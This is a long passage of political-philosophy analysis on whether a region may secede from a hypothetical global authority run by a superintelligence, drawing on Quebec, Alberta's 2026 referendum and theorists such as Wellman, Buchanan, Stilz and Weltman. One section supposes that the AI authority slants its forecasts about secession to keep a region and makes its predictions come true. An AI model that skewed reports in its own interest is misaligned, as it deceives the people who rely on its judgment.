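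The strongest argument for a simple majority is that it favours neither side. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike, always gives a result (even if only a tie), and lets one changed vote break a tie. Under a two-thirds rule, each vote to stay counts as much as two votes to leave. A simple majority also fits Beran's aim of leaving as few people as possible under a government they don't want.

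People who want a higher threshold argue that leaving is hard to reverse, so a small and possibly temporary majority shouldn't be able to choose it. This is a good argument in Scotland or Quebec. It is weaker under a global authority, which would still exist if R regretted leaving and might well take R back. Staying could be harder to undo, because R's people may gradually forget how to run a country.

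A rule based on all electors is also flawed because it counts the 5 million people who didn't vote as votes to stay, although some were probably ill or indifferent. It also rewards the authority's supporters for staying at home.

High thresholds also give politicians a reason to redraw the map. Suppose R's leaders dropped D and then some mixed areas with 3 million voters, of whom 1.3 million wanted to leave. In the remaining territory, 10 million of 15 million voters, exactly two-thirds, would have voted to leave without anybody changing their mind.

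A simple majority that R's voters confirm in a second vote a few years later is a better safeguard than a two-thirds rule. The second vote addresses the worry about temporary majorities by testing whether the majority lasts, and it doesn't give a minority a permanent veto.

### Regions within regions

If district D is allowed to stay behind when region R leaves, a town in D might want to go with R, and a street in that town might want to stay. Secession is recursive when a district withdraws from a region that has itself withdrawn or is about to. The domino objection is that accepting the first departure leaves no principled place to stop. One version concerns ever smaller pieces within R, and the other concerns more regions following R out of the authority.

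The usual reply is that small units can't govern themselves, so they fail Wellman's viability conditions. This rules out streets and villages, but many larger units would still qualify. If 4 million people are enough for a state, a world of 8 billion could divide into about 2,000 states, ten times today's number. Iceland governs itself with about 400,000 people, and a world divided into states of that size would have about 20,000.

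The reply doesn't apply to D, because D's people want to keep the government they have and so don't need to be able to run a state. Neither would a village of 500 that wanted the same thing. A superintelligence could probably provide courts and clinics to hundreds of such villages scattered across R. R's own viability limits how many could stay, because with too many gaps in its territory R couldn't maintain roads, chase criminals or collect taxes. Losing D alone wouldn't cause that, although R would need a right of passage to the sea if D has its only ports.

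Switzerland has tried voting in stages. In June 1974, the Jura districts of the canton of Bern voted narrowly to form a canton of their own. In March 1975, the southern districts, where most voters had opposed the new canton, voted to stay with Bern. That September, communes along the new boundary voted on which canton to belong to. The town of Moutier voted by a tiny margin to stay with Bern, but chose Jura in a later vote and joined it at the start of 2026.

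The process ended because the organisers had named the commune as the smallest unit and every commune was choosing between the same two cantons. It was also easier than it would be in R, because both cantons belonged to one peaceful country.

Yugoslavia is the usual example of one secession leading to others. After Slovenia and Croatia left in 1991, Macedonia and Bosnia followed, and Serb-held areas of Croatia and Bosnia tried to break away from the new states by force. Viability conditions wouldn't have prevented any of the first four departures, because all four countries have governed themselves ever since. Such conditions are therefore a good answer to the fear of absurdly small states but a much weaker one to the fear that one departure will cause others.

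The founding vote against the authority gives a rough idea of how many of R's neighbours might follow it out. About 1.5 billion people outside R voted no. If they form majorities in dozens of regions, many of those regions might ask to leave. That would be a reason to doubt the authority's claim to rule those regions, but not by itself a reason to keep R.

### A clear majority on a clear question

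Quebec voted on sovereignty on 30 October 1995, and 49.4% were in favour on a turnout of more than 93%. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether a province could leave unilaterally. In the *Quebec Secession Reference* of 1998, the Court held that neither Canadian nor international law allowed this, but that the rest of Canada couldn't ignore a vote to leave. Feasby (2025) writes in *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre* that the federal government must negotiate the terms of separation if a clear majority votes for independence on a clear question.

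The Court avoided the boundary problem by refusing to say whose majority wins. A majority in Quebec and a majority in Canada would both be legitimate, and neither could override the other, so they would have to negotiate. A regional vote to leave would then oblige the other side to discuss moving the border, but wouldn't move it. This would suit R, since it gives weight both to R's 12 million votes to leave and to the 2.48 billion that founded the authority. The same reasoning would give D's majority a place in the talks.

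The Court did not define "clear" and left the matter to politicians. Parliament responded with the Clarity Act of 2000. Before a province votes, the House of Commons decides whether the question is clear. A question isn't clear if it only seeks a mandate to negotiate, or if it obscures the choice by combining independence with an economic partnership, as Quebec's question did in 1995. After the vote, the House decides whether the majority is clear, taking into account its size, the turnout and anything else it considers relevant. The Act sets no percentage. Quebec's legislature responded the same year with a law under which 50% plus one vote is enough.

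A rule that leaves out a number avoids treating 59.9% very differently from 60.1%, but it lets the government that stands to lose territory decide how large a majority was needed after it has seen the result. R's leaders would have good reason to reject such a rule if the authority applied it.

Quebec had a case like district D. Just before the 1995 referendum, the Cree and the Inuit of northern Quebec held separate votes, and more than nine in ten of those voting opposed being taken out of Canada. The Clarity Act requires negotiators to address borders and the claims of Indigenous peoples, so a province that votes to leave can't assume it will keep all its land.

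### Alberta's vote about a vote

Alberta voted on 19 October 2026, after more than a year of legal disputes over whether it could hold a referendum and what the question should be. The province's Citizen Initiative Act lets voters force a referendum by petition. In 2025, the separatist Mitch Sylvestre proposed one on whether Alberta should become a sovereign country, and the chief electoral officer asked the courts whether the Act allowed it.

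In December 2025, Justice Colin Feasby ruled that Sylvestre's independence proposal did not comply with the Act, which then barred citizens from proposing anything that would contravene constitutional or treaty rights. He found that independence would contravene both, but said that a province may hold a referendum on it. Within a week, the legislature had removed the restriction, and Sylvestre applied again.

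Justice Shaina Leonard quashed the approval of his new petition on 13 May 2026. Bankes (2026), in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*, sets out her three grounds. The electoral officer had misapplied the amended Act, he had failed to consider Feasby's ruling, and Alberta had breached its duty to consult First Nations, the Indigenous peoples whose treaties cover most of the province. Bankes points out that the first ground was enough to decide the case and that any party with standing could have raised it, although the case is often described as a victory for the duty to consult.

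Alberta's cabinet then wrote its own question. According to Elections Alberta's *Referendum*, voters had to choose between remaining a province and having the government start the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. The cabinet ordered that the result of this vote would not be binding.

*Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) reports 1,556,316 votes (74.9%) for remaining and 520,233 (25.1%) for starting the process, on a turnout of 70.4%. Global News' *Alberta referendum saw 70.4% turnout* calls this the highest turnout in a provincewide vote since at least 1975. About 53% of all electors therefore voted to remain, so the status quo would have won under any of the rules in the table. Thresholds matter when a result is close, as it is in R.

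Thresholds also matter in deciding whether to hold a vote at all. A petition like Sylvestre's originally needed signatures from 20% of electors in at least two-thirds of the electoral districts. In 2025, Alberta's government lowered this to 10% of the votes cast at the last election, or 177,732 signatures. Sylvestre's petition had 222,597 verified signatures, about 7.5% of electors, according to Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026). daveberta's *Six takeaways from Alberta’s Referendum and what’s next* (2026) notes that the separatist option got fewer votes in October than the number of signatures the original law would have required.

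A low threshold for holding a vote is easier to defend than a low threshold for leaving, because the worst result of an unneeded vote is an expensive campaign. A low threshold for holding a vote would also prevent the authority from blocking one in R by declaring that nobody there wants it.

### What a vote to leave means

Alberta's separatists received a quarter of the votes in a referendum on whether to start the process of leaving Canada, not on leaving itself. In KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026), an Edmonton voter said he had voted to start the process to send a message to Ottawa, although he wants Alberta to stay. Ian Brodie, a political scientist in Calgary, called the question "very soft". Global News' *Alberta referendum voters reject separatism, choose to stay in Canada* (2026) cites a January Ipsos poll in which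 about three in ten Albertans supported independence, but only half of those remained committed once they considered the costs.

A question about starting a process probably attracts protest votes because voters don't expect to have to live with the result. The Clarity Act rejects questions that only ask for a mandate to negotiate, so even a large majority for Alberta's second option would probably not have triggered the duty to negotiate.

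This could easily have affected R's result. If 2 million of the 12 million people who voted to leave did so only to get a better deal, R was really evenly divided. A judge would also need to know the wording of R's ballot, which the invented case doesn't include. A yes to "Should R become an independent state outside the global authority?" would be good evidence of what R's people want, but a yes to "Should R's government seek a new relationship with the authority?" would be evidence only that they are dissatisfied.

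A two-stage vote can still be useful if the stages are in the right order. R could vote first on independence, negotiate, and then vote again when people know what they would give up by leaving. Alberta's second vote, as its government described it, would have been the binding one, but voters might still have known little about the terms.

### Asking again

When referendums can be repeated, separatists need to win only one. Suppose chance events such as a recession or a scandal give them a 20% chance of winning any given referendum. If the votes are independent, the chance of at least one win in five attempts is about 67%. If separatists had to win two votes in a row, their chance of winning any given pair would be only 4%. Real referendums aren't independent, because voters remember the last one, but the example shows why a confirming vote protects better against a lucky result than a modestly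 higher threshold.

Alberta has no rule about when the question may return. The premier, Danielle Smith, promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she is in office (AM800 CKLW, *‘I will honour this mandate’*, 2026), but she can't bind her successor. She is also continuing the appeal against Leonard's ruling, and the opposition leader, Naheed Nenshi, says Albertans might have to vote again if the appeal succeeds (Hunt, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*, 2026).

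A minimum interval of perhaps ten years between referendums would give R's people some peace between campaigns. It should apply to the authority too, because otherwise the authority could lose a referendum and keep calling new ones until it persuaded enough voters.

### Groups with a claim older than the border

Some groups inside a departing region have grounds to object whatever their size. Canada made Treaties 6, 7 and 8 with First Nations before Alberta existed. Feasby found that an independent Alberta wouldn't be a party to these treaties, and that First Nations wouldn't have to accept it as one. An international border would also cut across lands where the treaties guarantee First Nations the freedom to hunt and travel.

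Leonard found that Alberta had to consult First Nations before the petition process began, because the law made every step after a petition's approval compulsory if enough people signed. Smith argues that a petition only asks the government to consider a policy, so there is nothing yet to consult about. The dispute is still before the Court of Appeal. *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition* (Farrell, 2026) reports that one of that court's judges, Alice Woolley, has expressed unease about parts of Leonard's decision, specifically how she read the amended Act.

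In Alberta's referendum on separation, nearly 95% of voters at 61 polling stations on reserves and Métis settlements chose to remain in Canada, according to a Globe and Mail analysis summarised in HeadTopics' *Indigenous Turnout Surges in Alberta Referendum to Reject Separation*. But the First Nations' treaty claims would be just as strong if that vote had been close, or if 95% of other Albertans had voted to leave.

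District D has no such treaty, so its claim depends on the principle that R itself relies on. Suppose an Indigenous people in R had a treaty with the old state that guaranteed its lands. R's leaders would need to consult that people before putting independence on the ballot, and they couldn't take its land out of the authority just by outvoting it. The authority's founders would have owed it the same ten years earlier, because replacing the old state meant replacing a party to the treaty. A worldwide majority had no more right to do that without asking than R's majority has now.

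## How much harm defeats the claim?

Even if R's vote was clear, its leaders have consulted everyone they should, and district D is free to stay with the authority, R could still lose its claim if leaving would cause enough deaths. Most philosophers of secession accept this in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, all existing theories give the risks too little weight, and the right to secede should vary with the danger.

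### Croatia and Norway

The encyclopedia's argument is based on two cases. When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, Croats and Serbs had a history of mass violence. Croatia's government declared independence without acknowledging that several nations lived there or committing itself to minority rights. Croatia's Serbs remembered Croat massacres of Serbs in the Second World War, so Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilised them. Bosnia's Muslims were ready to fight rather than join a Serb-dominated state that would probably drop Yugoslavia's power-sharing. Few people who knew the region expected a peaceful outcome, and the fighting could have spread to neighbouring countries, as it did in 1914.

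Norway left Sweden in 1905 without a war. The two peoples had no recent massacres to avenge, and Norway already had its own parliament, constitution and settled border. The encyclopedia groups Quebec and Scotland with Norway. By its account, Canada probably wouldn't use force even if Quebec left without negotiating, and Britain has indicated that it wouldn't resist a strong Scottish majority whose leaders behaved reasonably.

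In a case like Norway's, choice theory gives the better answer. Sweden would have been unreasonable to demand that Norwegians first prove they were victims of serious injustice. In a case like Croatia's, remedial theory does better, because a majority's wish for its own state isn't a good enough reason to risk a massacre. The resulting scale looks roughly like this:

| What the group has suffered | Little risk of violence | Serious risk of war | Risk of nuclear war |
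|---|---|---|---|
| No serious injustice | May secede | Autonomy at most | Autonomy at most |
| Extreme violence or gross abuses | May secede | May secede as a last resort | Perhaps not even then |

Norway's secession looks safer in hindsight than it did at the time. Norway and Sweden both mobilised troops in 1905 while their negotiators met in Karlstad. The settlement created a neutral zone along the border, required Norway to dismantle fortifications there, and sent later disputes to arbitration. So good terms can reduce the danger of a secession.

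### Does danger remove the right or outweigh it?

Wellman could accept all this and keep his theory. He could say that a majority in a dangerous region still has a right to secede, but that preventing a war matters more.

A remedial theorist would answer that a high risk "undercuts, rather than overrides" the right, in the encyclopedia's phrase. A claim-right exists only if others have a duty not to interfere. If a secession is likely to cause mass killing, and the secessionists aren't suffering violence or serious injustice themselves, other states have no such duty, so the secessionists have no claim-right. Those states may even have a duty to intervene.

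This argument assumes that the duty not to interfere settles what other states should do, but a defeasible right comes with defeasible duties. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help at a road accident still owes the friend an explanation. In the same way, other governments might have a duty to let a region go and a stronger duty to prevent a massacre. According to the encyclopedia, choice theorists can take this position, and the choice between the two descriptions is a basic theoretical question.

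Whether danger removes R's right to leave or only outweighs it affects what the authority would owe R if R had to stay. If danger removes the right, the authority owes R nothing on account of it until the danger passes. If danger only outweighs the right, the authority should do something for R in the meantime, such as giving it more autonomy and working to make a later departure safe.

### Harm to people outside the dispute

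Wellman has a further difficulty because he already lets some dangers remove the right. If R fails the viability conditions, it has no right to secede. But if its departure would start a war in a third country, he would have to say that R has the right but something outweighs it. The encyclopedia calls this distinction arbitrary. A regional war is at least as bad as a badly run state, and two well-governed states can still fight each other.

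Altman and Wellman could reply that the viability conditions already protect outsiders, since everybody benefits from neighbours that can govern themselves. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the right should depend partly on an outsider's interest in having competent neighbours but not on her interest in not being shelled.

They have a better answer in Wellman's view that a state's claim to a region rests on need. The viability conditions concern whether the state needs the region to govern and whether the people there need its government. Danger to a third country has no bearing on either need, so it makes sense to count it separately, as something that can outweigh a right. This defends the distinction but gives no guidance on how much danger is enough to outweigh the right.

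The dispute nearly disappears under a global authority, because almost everyone who would otherwise be an outsider lives in the remainder. But the remainder condition protects them only from losing a working government. If R's departure set off riots that killed 10,000 people on other continents, the authority could still govern, so R would meet the condition and the deaths would have to count against R in some other way.

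A secession can also do harm by example. Morris, in his review of Wellman's book, observes that the break-up of Czechoslovakia had little effect on European politics, while the departure of Chechnya from Russia or Tibet from China might lead others to try the same. The encyclopedia adds that if governments stand aside whenever a local majority leaves, their restraint may become a rule of customary international law. With no impartial body to check claims, groups that don't meet Wellman's conditions would then rely on the rule too. In *The morality of secession*, Wellman (2010) argues that Buchanan overestimates the case against changing international law to allow secession without prior injustice.

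This worry is weaker for R, because customary law grows out of the behaviour of many states and here there is only one government. The authority could examine R's case, let R withdraw, and publish reasons that don't apply to a region with a weaker case. Other regions might still be encouraged by R's success, but they would have to make their own arguments.

### Institutions that can contain the danger

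In Buchanan's later work, a group's right to secede depends partly on whether existing institutions, including regional and international ones, can contain the risks of its departure. A theory of secession therefore needs principles and also facts about which important interests a departure would endanger and how well anyone could protect them. The same majority with the same grievances might have a right to leave where peacekeepers and courts are strong but not where they are weak.

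Buchanan had ordinary states and international bodies in mind, so applying his view to a global authority is an inference. It supports R's claim, because most of what made Croatia's secession dangerous would be missing. R would have no neighbouring army ready to seize its territory, the authority could stop militias from arming, and its courts could settle fairly who owns the railways and reservoirs. R's case would be closer to Norway's than to Croatia's, so it would be excessive to demand proof of serious injustice first. The authority also can't easily claim that it has made war impossible and then hold R back because R's departure might cause one.

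A remedial theorist could object that R is leaving the institution that keeps the peace, and that the 8 million people who voted to stay would then depend on R's police and courts. The danger to them is real but limited, because the authority would still control everything around R and could insist on guarantees for them before leaving R. Weapons that require rules covering everyone are a separate problem, and may justify the authority in keeping a few powers over R.

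Whether the risks defeat R's claim depends on what the authority can do about them, whatever it chooses to do. Otherwise, the authority could end R's right by announcing that it would no longer police the border.

### When the ruler is the danger

So far the authority has appeared as a peacekeeper, but its own reaction to a withdrawal may be the main danger. Suppose the people who instruct it announce that they will retake R by force, and observers expect 50,000 deaths. R's departure then looks as dangerous as Croatia's, although the authority would do all the killing. If a judge simply adds up the expected deaths, R has no right to leave. Any government could get the same verdict by making the same threat, and a more brutal threat would work better, so regions could leave only authorities that were unwilling to use such violence.

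The encyclopedia's argument doesn't distinguish dangers by who causes them, but its reasoning about duties allows the distinction. Different parties owe R a duty not to interfere, and one may lose that duty while another keeps it. Suppose the authority threatens a massacre if R leaves. A third country that could prevent the massacre only by blocking R's departure might have no duty to stand aside. The authority could prevent it by not committing it, so its own threat can't release it from the duty. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about a kidnapper. The kidnapper may be right that the parents should pay, since they will otherwise lose their child, but he can't decently offer this as his justification for demanding the money.

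R therefore keeps its claim against the authority. But R's leaders still have to think about the 50,000 people, and they might do wrong by declaring independence even if the authority would do a greater wrong by attacking. A responsible government in R would probably wait, or accept autonomy for now. The threat would then succeed, which is a bad result, but its success would not mean that R never had a claim.

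The same reasoning applies to R's conduct. The danger in Croatia came partly from a government that offered its minorities no guarantees. If R's leaders sent police to hold D by force, they couldn't blame the authority for all the fighting that followed. A fair estimate of the risk would therefore assume that R treats its minorities properly and that the authority doesn't attack. On those assumptions, a global authority could let most regions go without much bloodshed.

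### Leaving only if the world becomes more just

Weltman, in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, goes much further and makes the right to secede depend entirely on consequences. On his theory, a group has this right if and only if the world would be more just with the border where the group wants it. "Cosmopolitan" means that everyone's claims to justice count equally, whatever country they live in. Readers can supply whichever cosmopolitan theory of justice they prefer. Weltman admits that the result is barely a right, because a group loses it whenever secession wouldn't make the world more just.

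He illustrates the theory with California. If California pays more in federal taxes than it gets back, and the transfer makes the world more just, it may not leave even if every Californian wants to. If an independent California would open its border to migrants and so make the world more just, it may leave although nobody has mistreated it. If its departure would leave the United States too poor to carry out an unjust coup in South America, California might even have a duty to leave. No remedial theory would count preventing the coup as a reason, since the people it would harm don't live in California.

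R resembles the California that may not leave because it pays so much. Suppose the authority spends a tenth of R's 60 billion dollars a year on clinics that save one life for every 10,000 dollars. R's money then saves 600,000 lives a year, and independence would have to do enormous good to make up for losing them. R could answer by continuing to pay after it leaves. Otherwise, if the payments did more good elsewhere than in R, Weltman's theory would require R to stay.

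R would also lose its complaint about the founding. Like Beitz, Weltman accepts that annexation, and even colonial rule, would not be wrong in itself if it made the world more just, though he thinks actual colonialism was plainly unjust. He relies on an argument by the political theorist Laura Valentini. If colonial rule is wrong because it overrides the wills of individuals, then no government is legitimate without the consent of every citizen. If it is wrong because it overrides the will of a group, then groups matter more than their members, and a tyrannical state's will would deserve respect even when most of its people want someone to override it. On this view R's people can object to how the authority treats them, but not merely to being ruled by it.

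Weltman argues that anyone who believes in equal concern for all people must conclude that justice always comes before self-determination. He imagines a group that wants to secede and spend its money on a fancy opera house, when its present state would use the money to save five million foreigners from starvation. Letting the group secede would put self-determination before justice, as choice theory does. If the group may not secede, justice comes first in this case, and Weltman sees no reason why it shouldn't in every other.

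A woman may spend her evening at home even if she could do more good by volunteering, but not if a child is drowning in her garden. Wellman can likewise respect a group's decision when overriding it would do somewhat more good, and still say that five million deaths are too many. His view leaves the threshold vague, and both secessionists and governments will exploit this. Weltman's rule is clearer, but it would let a tiny loss of justice anywhere in the world defeat the wishes of 12 million voters.

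### When the best forecaster has a stake in the result

An obvious objection to Weltman is that nobody can tell whether a secession will make the world more just. He replies that other theories are hard to apply too. Spanish police raids disrupted Catalonia's vote in 2017, and under Saddam Hussein it was probably easier to see that independence would help Iraq's Kurds than to hold a fair referendum there. He adds that people who want a more practical test can adopt a theory of justice that looks for clear failures, such as a law that taxes one half of a country unfairly, and ask whether secession would correct them. He also distinguishes a standard from a procedure. "Buy the share that will rise most" is a correct standard for an investor who wants profit, although it doesn't tell her which share to buy.

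Under a global authority the difficulty changes, because a superintelligence may predict the effects of R's departure far better than anyone else can, but it also runs the government that R wants to leave.

Suppose a judge thinks R's departure is equally likely to make the world less just or to do no harm. If an impartial forecaster who is right 95% of the time warns of harm, the judge should be 95% confident of harm. But suppose the warning comes from the authority, which wants to keep R and warns of harm in 95% of the cases where a departure would do harm and 80% of the cases where it wouldn't. Its warning should raise the judge's confidence only to about 54%. If the authority said instead that R could leave safely, the judge should be 80% confident that this was true, because the admission goes against the authority's interest.

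These numbers are invented, but they show that greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster that always knew the truth could still slant its reports, and R's people would have trouble detecting the bias. The authority could also make its forecast come true, for example by predicting that an independent R would be poor and then refusing to trade with it.

This matters most for theories that rely on forecasts. Beran's theory mainly requires a fair count of votes, and Buchanan's original theory mainly requires evidence of past wrongs, which witnesses and documents can supply. A right that varies with risk requires a forecast of violence, and outsiders can make a rough one from weapons, recent killings and the treatment of minorities. Weltman's theory requires a comparison between two futures for the entire world. Only the authority could make that comparison with much confidence,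 so R would in effect have to ask the authority for permission to leave.

### Using force

Even if R has no right to leave, it doesn't follow that the authority may stop it by force. A tenant who stays on after her lease ends has no right to the flat, but her landlord may not beat her to make her leave. The encyclopedia calls it remarkable that theorists of secession have barely discussed this distinction. Mainstream just war theory permits force only to remedy very serious injustices or protect very important rights, and only if the harm is proportionate.

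Even if R has a right to leave and the authority refuses to close its tax offices or hand over the border posts, R's people may not be entitled to attack the officials inside. Remedial theory fits just war theory fairly well, because it grants the right to secede only to people who have suffered a serious injustice, and redressing one is an accepted reason for fighting. Choice theory fits badly if R's only reason for fighting is that a majority would prefer another government. A choice theorist could reply that people may resist a foreign invader who would govern them well, and that holding R against its will is a similar wrong. Like the complaint about annexation, this reply is strong only if R was an independent state before the founding.

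Suppose R has no right to leave, and its government stops sending taxes. The authority could sue, freeze R's accounts or refuse to accept its passports. Killing people to recover 2% of the global fund would be disproportionate. Force would be much easier to justify if the authority were defending people in D from an attack by R's militia, whether or not R had a right to secede.

However, proportionality would restrain a superintelligence less than it restrains an ordinary government. If the authority could end R's independence in an afternoon by locking officials out of their computers, nobody would have to die. Without the prospect of a destructive war to deter the authority, much more would depend on whether R has a right to withdraw. Some methods that look bloodless would still be deadly. R is surrounded, so a blockade that kept out food and medicine could kill more people than an invasion.

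If R does have the right, the authority would still have duties to R after independence. In an earlier dissertation, Weltman analyses the right to secede as the power to place others under duties not to interfere while the group sets up its state, to treat that state as they are obliged to treat any other, and not to annex it. An authority that let R go and took it back a year later would break the last of these duties, even if nobody was hurt. The duty of equal treatment is harder to apply, because there may be no other state to compare R with. R would then have no precedent to cite unless it and the authority had agreed what the authority owed an independent neighbour.

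## Negotiating autonomy or the terms of leaving

R and the authority could settle many of these questions by agreement. The authority would probably first offer R more control over its own affairs. If R still wanted to leave, the two sides would have to agree on money, on the people in R who want to stay, and on access to what the authority makes.

### Autonomy without a right to leave

Buchanan treats autonomy and secession as separate questions. Critics complain that his remedial theory of secession ignores nationalism, which usually drives separatists more than injustice does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theory covers only unilateral withdrawal, and that a remedial theorist can answer the complaint by also saying which groups deserve autonomy and when other countries should support them.

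R could therefore ask for control of its schools, courts and land law without first proving that anybody had wronged it. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in 1998. In a passage that Ryan (2017) quotes, the Court expects peoples normally to achieve self-determination inside the state they already belong to. Under a global authority every people would belong to the same state, so self-determination would normally mean autonomy.

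R would have no other countries to support it, so it would need terms that the authority couldn't change alone. Such an agreement might also strengthen R's later claim to leave, because Buchanan counts the persistent breach of autonomy agreements as an injustice. Lister (2015), in *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers*, doubts this ground for leaving because the reasons for an agreement can disappear over time, and keeping an outdated one may cause more injustice than dropping it. The authority could use this argument, since an AI that improves every year will keep finding new subjects that it could handle better than R. The two sides could prevent some of these disputes by setting a date to review the agreement and keeping the old terms if they can't agree on new ones.

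### Persistent minorities

Stilz gives the fullest account of who deserves autonomy. She thinks a legitimate state must provide basic justice and must also reflect its people's "shared will", meaning a widespread willingness to govern themselves together through common institutions. People who quarrel about taxes can share such a will, but people who don't want to belong to the state at all can't. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she says that a minority has a claim to govern itself if it meets three conditions:

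1. Over a significant period, its members have been unable to endorse taking part in their present state.
2. It has representative institutions of its own, tied to a territory, which its members endorse more willingly.
3. It can build at least minimally just institutions on that basis.

The state then has a strong reason to give the minority territorial autonomy, though other reasons can override it. The minority's aims must be compatible with basic justice, which excludes slaveholders who want a state in order to keep their slaves. It must also be feasible to meet those aims by redesigning institutions, which excludes socialists scattered across a country, who have no territory to govern. The group doesn't need a common culture, whereas Seymour would reserve the right to internal self-government for nations.

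R seems to qualify under Stilz's test. Its people rejected the authority at the founding and again ten years later, and its government could run most services after some preparation. R may be a permanent minority only on whether the authority should exist, but the test is about exactly that question.

R has a weaker claim under the principle that *Justifying Self-Determination* defends. The paper would also extend the powers of persistently alienated minorities, as long as this relieves their alienation without alienating other people or threatening their basic interests. But it defines alienation by a group's position in society, not its members' feelings. A group is alienated if others define it negatively or if its political position damages its members' civic standing. R's people have equal votes and nobody bars them from office, so their dislike of the authority wouldn't be enough unless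 people elsewhere began treating them as backward.

Even when a minority qualifies, Stilz usually recommends something short of independence. She accepts that there is often a moral right to secede if nearly everyone in the territory wants to, war is unlikely and both resulting states would be viable. If a bare majority wants to leave and a substantial group wants to stay, she prefers federalism, because it gives each side part of what it wants. R's 60 to 40 vote is much closer to the second case. Before talks about separation, she would want a clear proposal, a high turnout, and either a supermajority or repeated majorities. Turnout in R was 80%, but R has voted for independence only once.

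### When the complaint is about the ruler

Autonomy works well for a minority that wants different policies, such as schooling in its own language. It helps voters less if they object to being governed by a machine at all.

Stilz takes this complaint seriously because she thinks a state must reflect its people's judgments about both who should govern them and how. She disagrees with the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks democratic control is enough to reconcile a state's coercion with its citizens' freedom. In her view, a minority that never accepted the electorate as its own experiences the majority's decisions as alien, even if the votes are counted fairly.

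The end of colonial rule raised the same issue. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) compares theories of why colonies had to become independent. On the instrumentalist theory, colonial rule was wrong because colonies were governed unjustly, which was also Beitz's view, so a well-governed R would have no complaint. But good local government didn't satisfy India's nationalists. Britain gave the Indian provinces elected governments under an act of 1935, and the Congress party ran most of them from 1937. Its ministers controlled schools and irrigation, but they had no say when the viceroy declared India at war with Germany in 1939, so they resigned.

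How far autonomy could satisfy R's people depends on what they object to. If they dislike having machines as judges and teachers, R could employ humans instead, and the authority could give orders only to R's government. Human inspectors, some chosen by R, could enforce the rules on weapons. Someone who thinks that no machine should hold final power over humans would still object. Independence might not satisfy her either, since the same machine would govern R's neighbors and might still inspect R.

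The authority could also let individuals choose who provides some services. Stilz points out that property law, policing and transport can't differ from house to house, but clinics, schools and some civil courts could. A resident who trusts the AI could go to its doctors while her neighbour went to human ones. This might suit R's 12 million separatists and 8 million supporters of the authority better than any border would. It would cost more, and R would need a rule for lawsuits between people who had chosen different courts.

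Nobody can know beforehand whether autonomy would be enough, so R could try it for eight years and then vote again on leaving. If a majority still wanted to leave, that would be strong evidence that autonomy hadn't resolved the complaint, and R would have the repeated majority that Stilz asks for. In the meantime, R could train the judges and engineers it would need as an independent state.

### The secession of the rich

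Buchanan worried that a right to leave would let the "haves" abandon the "have-nots". Sam, in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, explains this worry in terms of duties. On most views, people owe more to fellow citizens than to foreigners, so a rich region can reduce what it owes by seceding. Unlike someone who makes a promise, who takes on a duty for another person's benefit, the region reduces its duties at other people's expense. Sam thinks this power needs limits, much as Locke thought that people could claim unowned land by working on it only if they left enough for others.

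Dietrich (2014) argues in *Secession of the rich* that theories of distributive justice don't support the objection. If we owe people help simply because they are people, that doesn't explain why we owe compatriots more. Theories that base the duty on cooperation also have trouble, because a duty to share the benefits of cooperating isn't obviously a duty to keep cooperating.

Dietrich's argument helps R less than it helps a region of an ordinary state. If R owes help to poor people simply as human beings, it owed them that help before the authority existed and will still owe it after leaving. The duty is then a reason for R to keep paying, but not a reason to make it stay. If the duty comes from cooperation, R can say that a worldwide vote made it cooperate against its will.

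Wellman also separates what a rich region owes from whether it may leave. At first he relied on the viability conditions, which let a region leave only if it shared whatever resources the remainder needed to function. Later, agreeing with Margaret Moore, he allowed that it might owe more. Similarly, a difference in wealth between spouses affects the divorce settlement but doesn't forbid the divorce, and the poorer spouse often receives much more than she needs to survive. On this view, R could owe substantial payments even though the authority could manage without them.

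The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the comparison with divorce fails because a court can make a former spouse pay, but no court or agency can make an independent state pay. This is a strong objection to relying on promises from, say, an independent Catalonia. A global authority, however, could enforce payments from R, since it surrounds R and probably controls the banks through which R would trade. It would also be a party to the settlement, so if it set the payments, decided whether R had paid and enforced its own decisions, it could find R in default whenever it wanted R back.

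The comparison has another flaw, because R never agreed to the marriage. R is more like someone seeking an annulment. Some legal systems let courts order financial support even after an annulment, which seems right, since people can come to depend on a spouse's income even if the marriage was invalid.

### What R would pay

Suppose R's net payment would have stayed at 60 billion dollars a year. In the tapering settlement, R pays the full amount in its first year of independence and 6 billion less each year after that.

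| Settlement | Year 1 | Year 10 | Ten-year total | Fund's ten-year loss | After year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No continuing payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | $600 billion | Nothing |
| Ten-year taper | $60 billion | $6 billion | $330 billion | $270 billion | Nothing |
| Full payment | $60 billion | $60 billion | $600 billion | 0 | $60 billion a year |

R could argue that it owes nothing because it never joined. If its payments have been steady, it has already given about 600 billion dollars to a government it voted against, and if the founding was an annexation, it might ask for some of that back. But if R paid nothing, the 3 trillion dollar fund would immediately shrink by 2%, and people who never wronged R would lose clinics or pensions.

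The taper fits Buchanan's view, as Sam reports it, that a rich region should compensate others who relied on its continued membership. The fund would lose only 0.2% a year, and growth of 1% a year elsewhere would add nearly 30 billion dollars, about five times the annual loss. R could answer that it announced its refusal at the founding, so anyone who planned on its money took a risk. That is a fair answer to the authority's officials, but not to a patient who didn't know where her clinic's money came from.

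Full payment makes sense if R's duty to the world's poor is as large after independence as before. But R would then pay as much as a member and have no vote on how the authority spends the money. R could reasonably ask for a say, or for the right to choose which programmes it supports.

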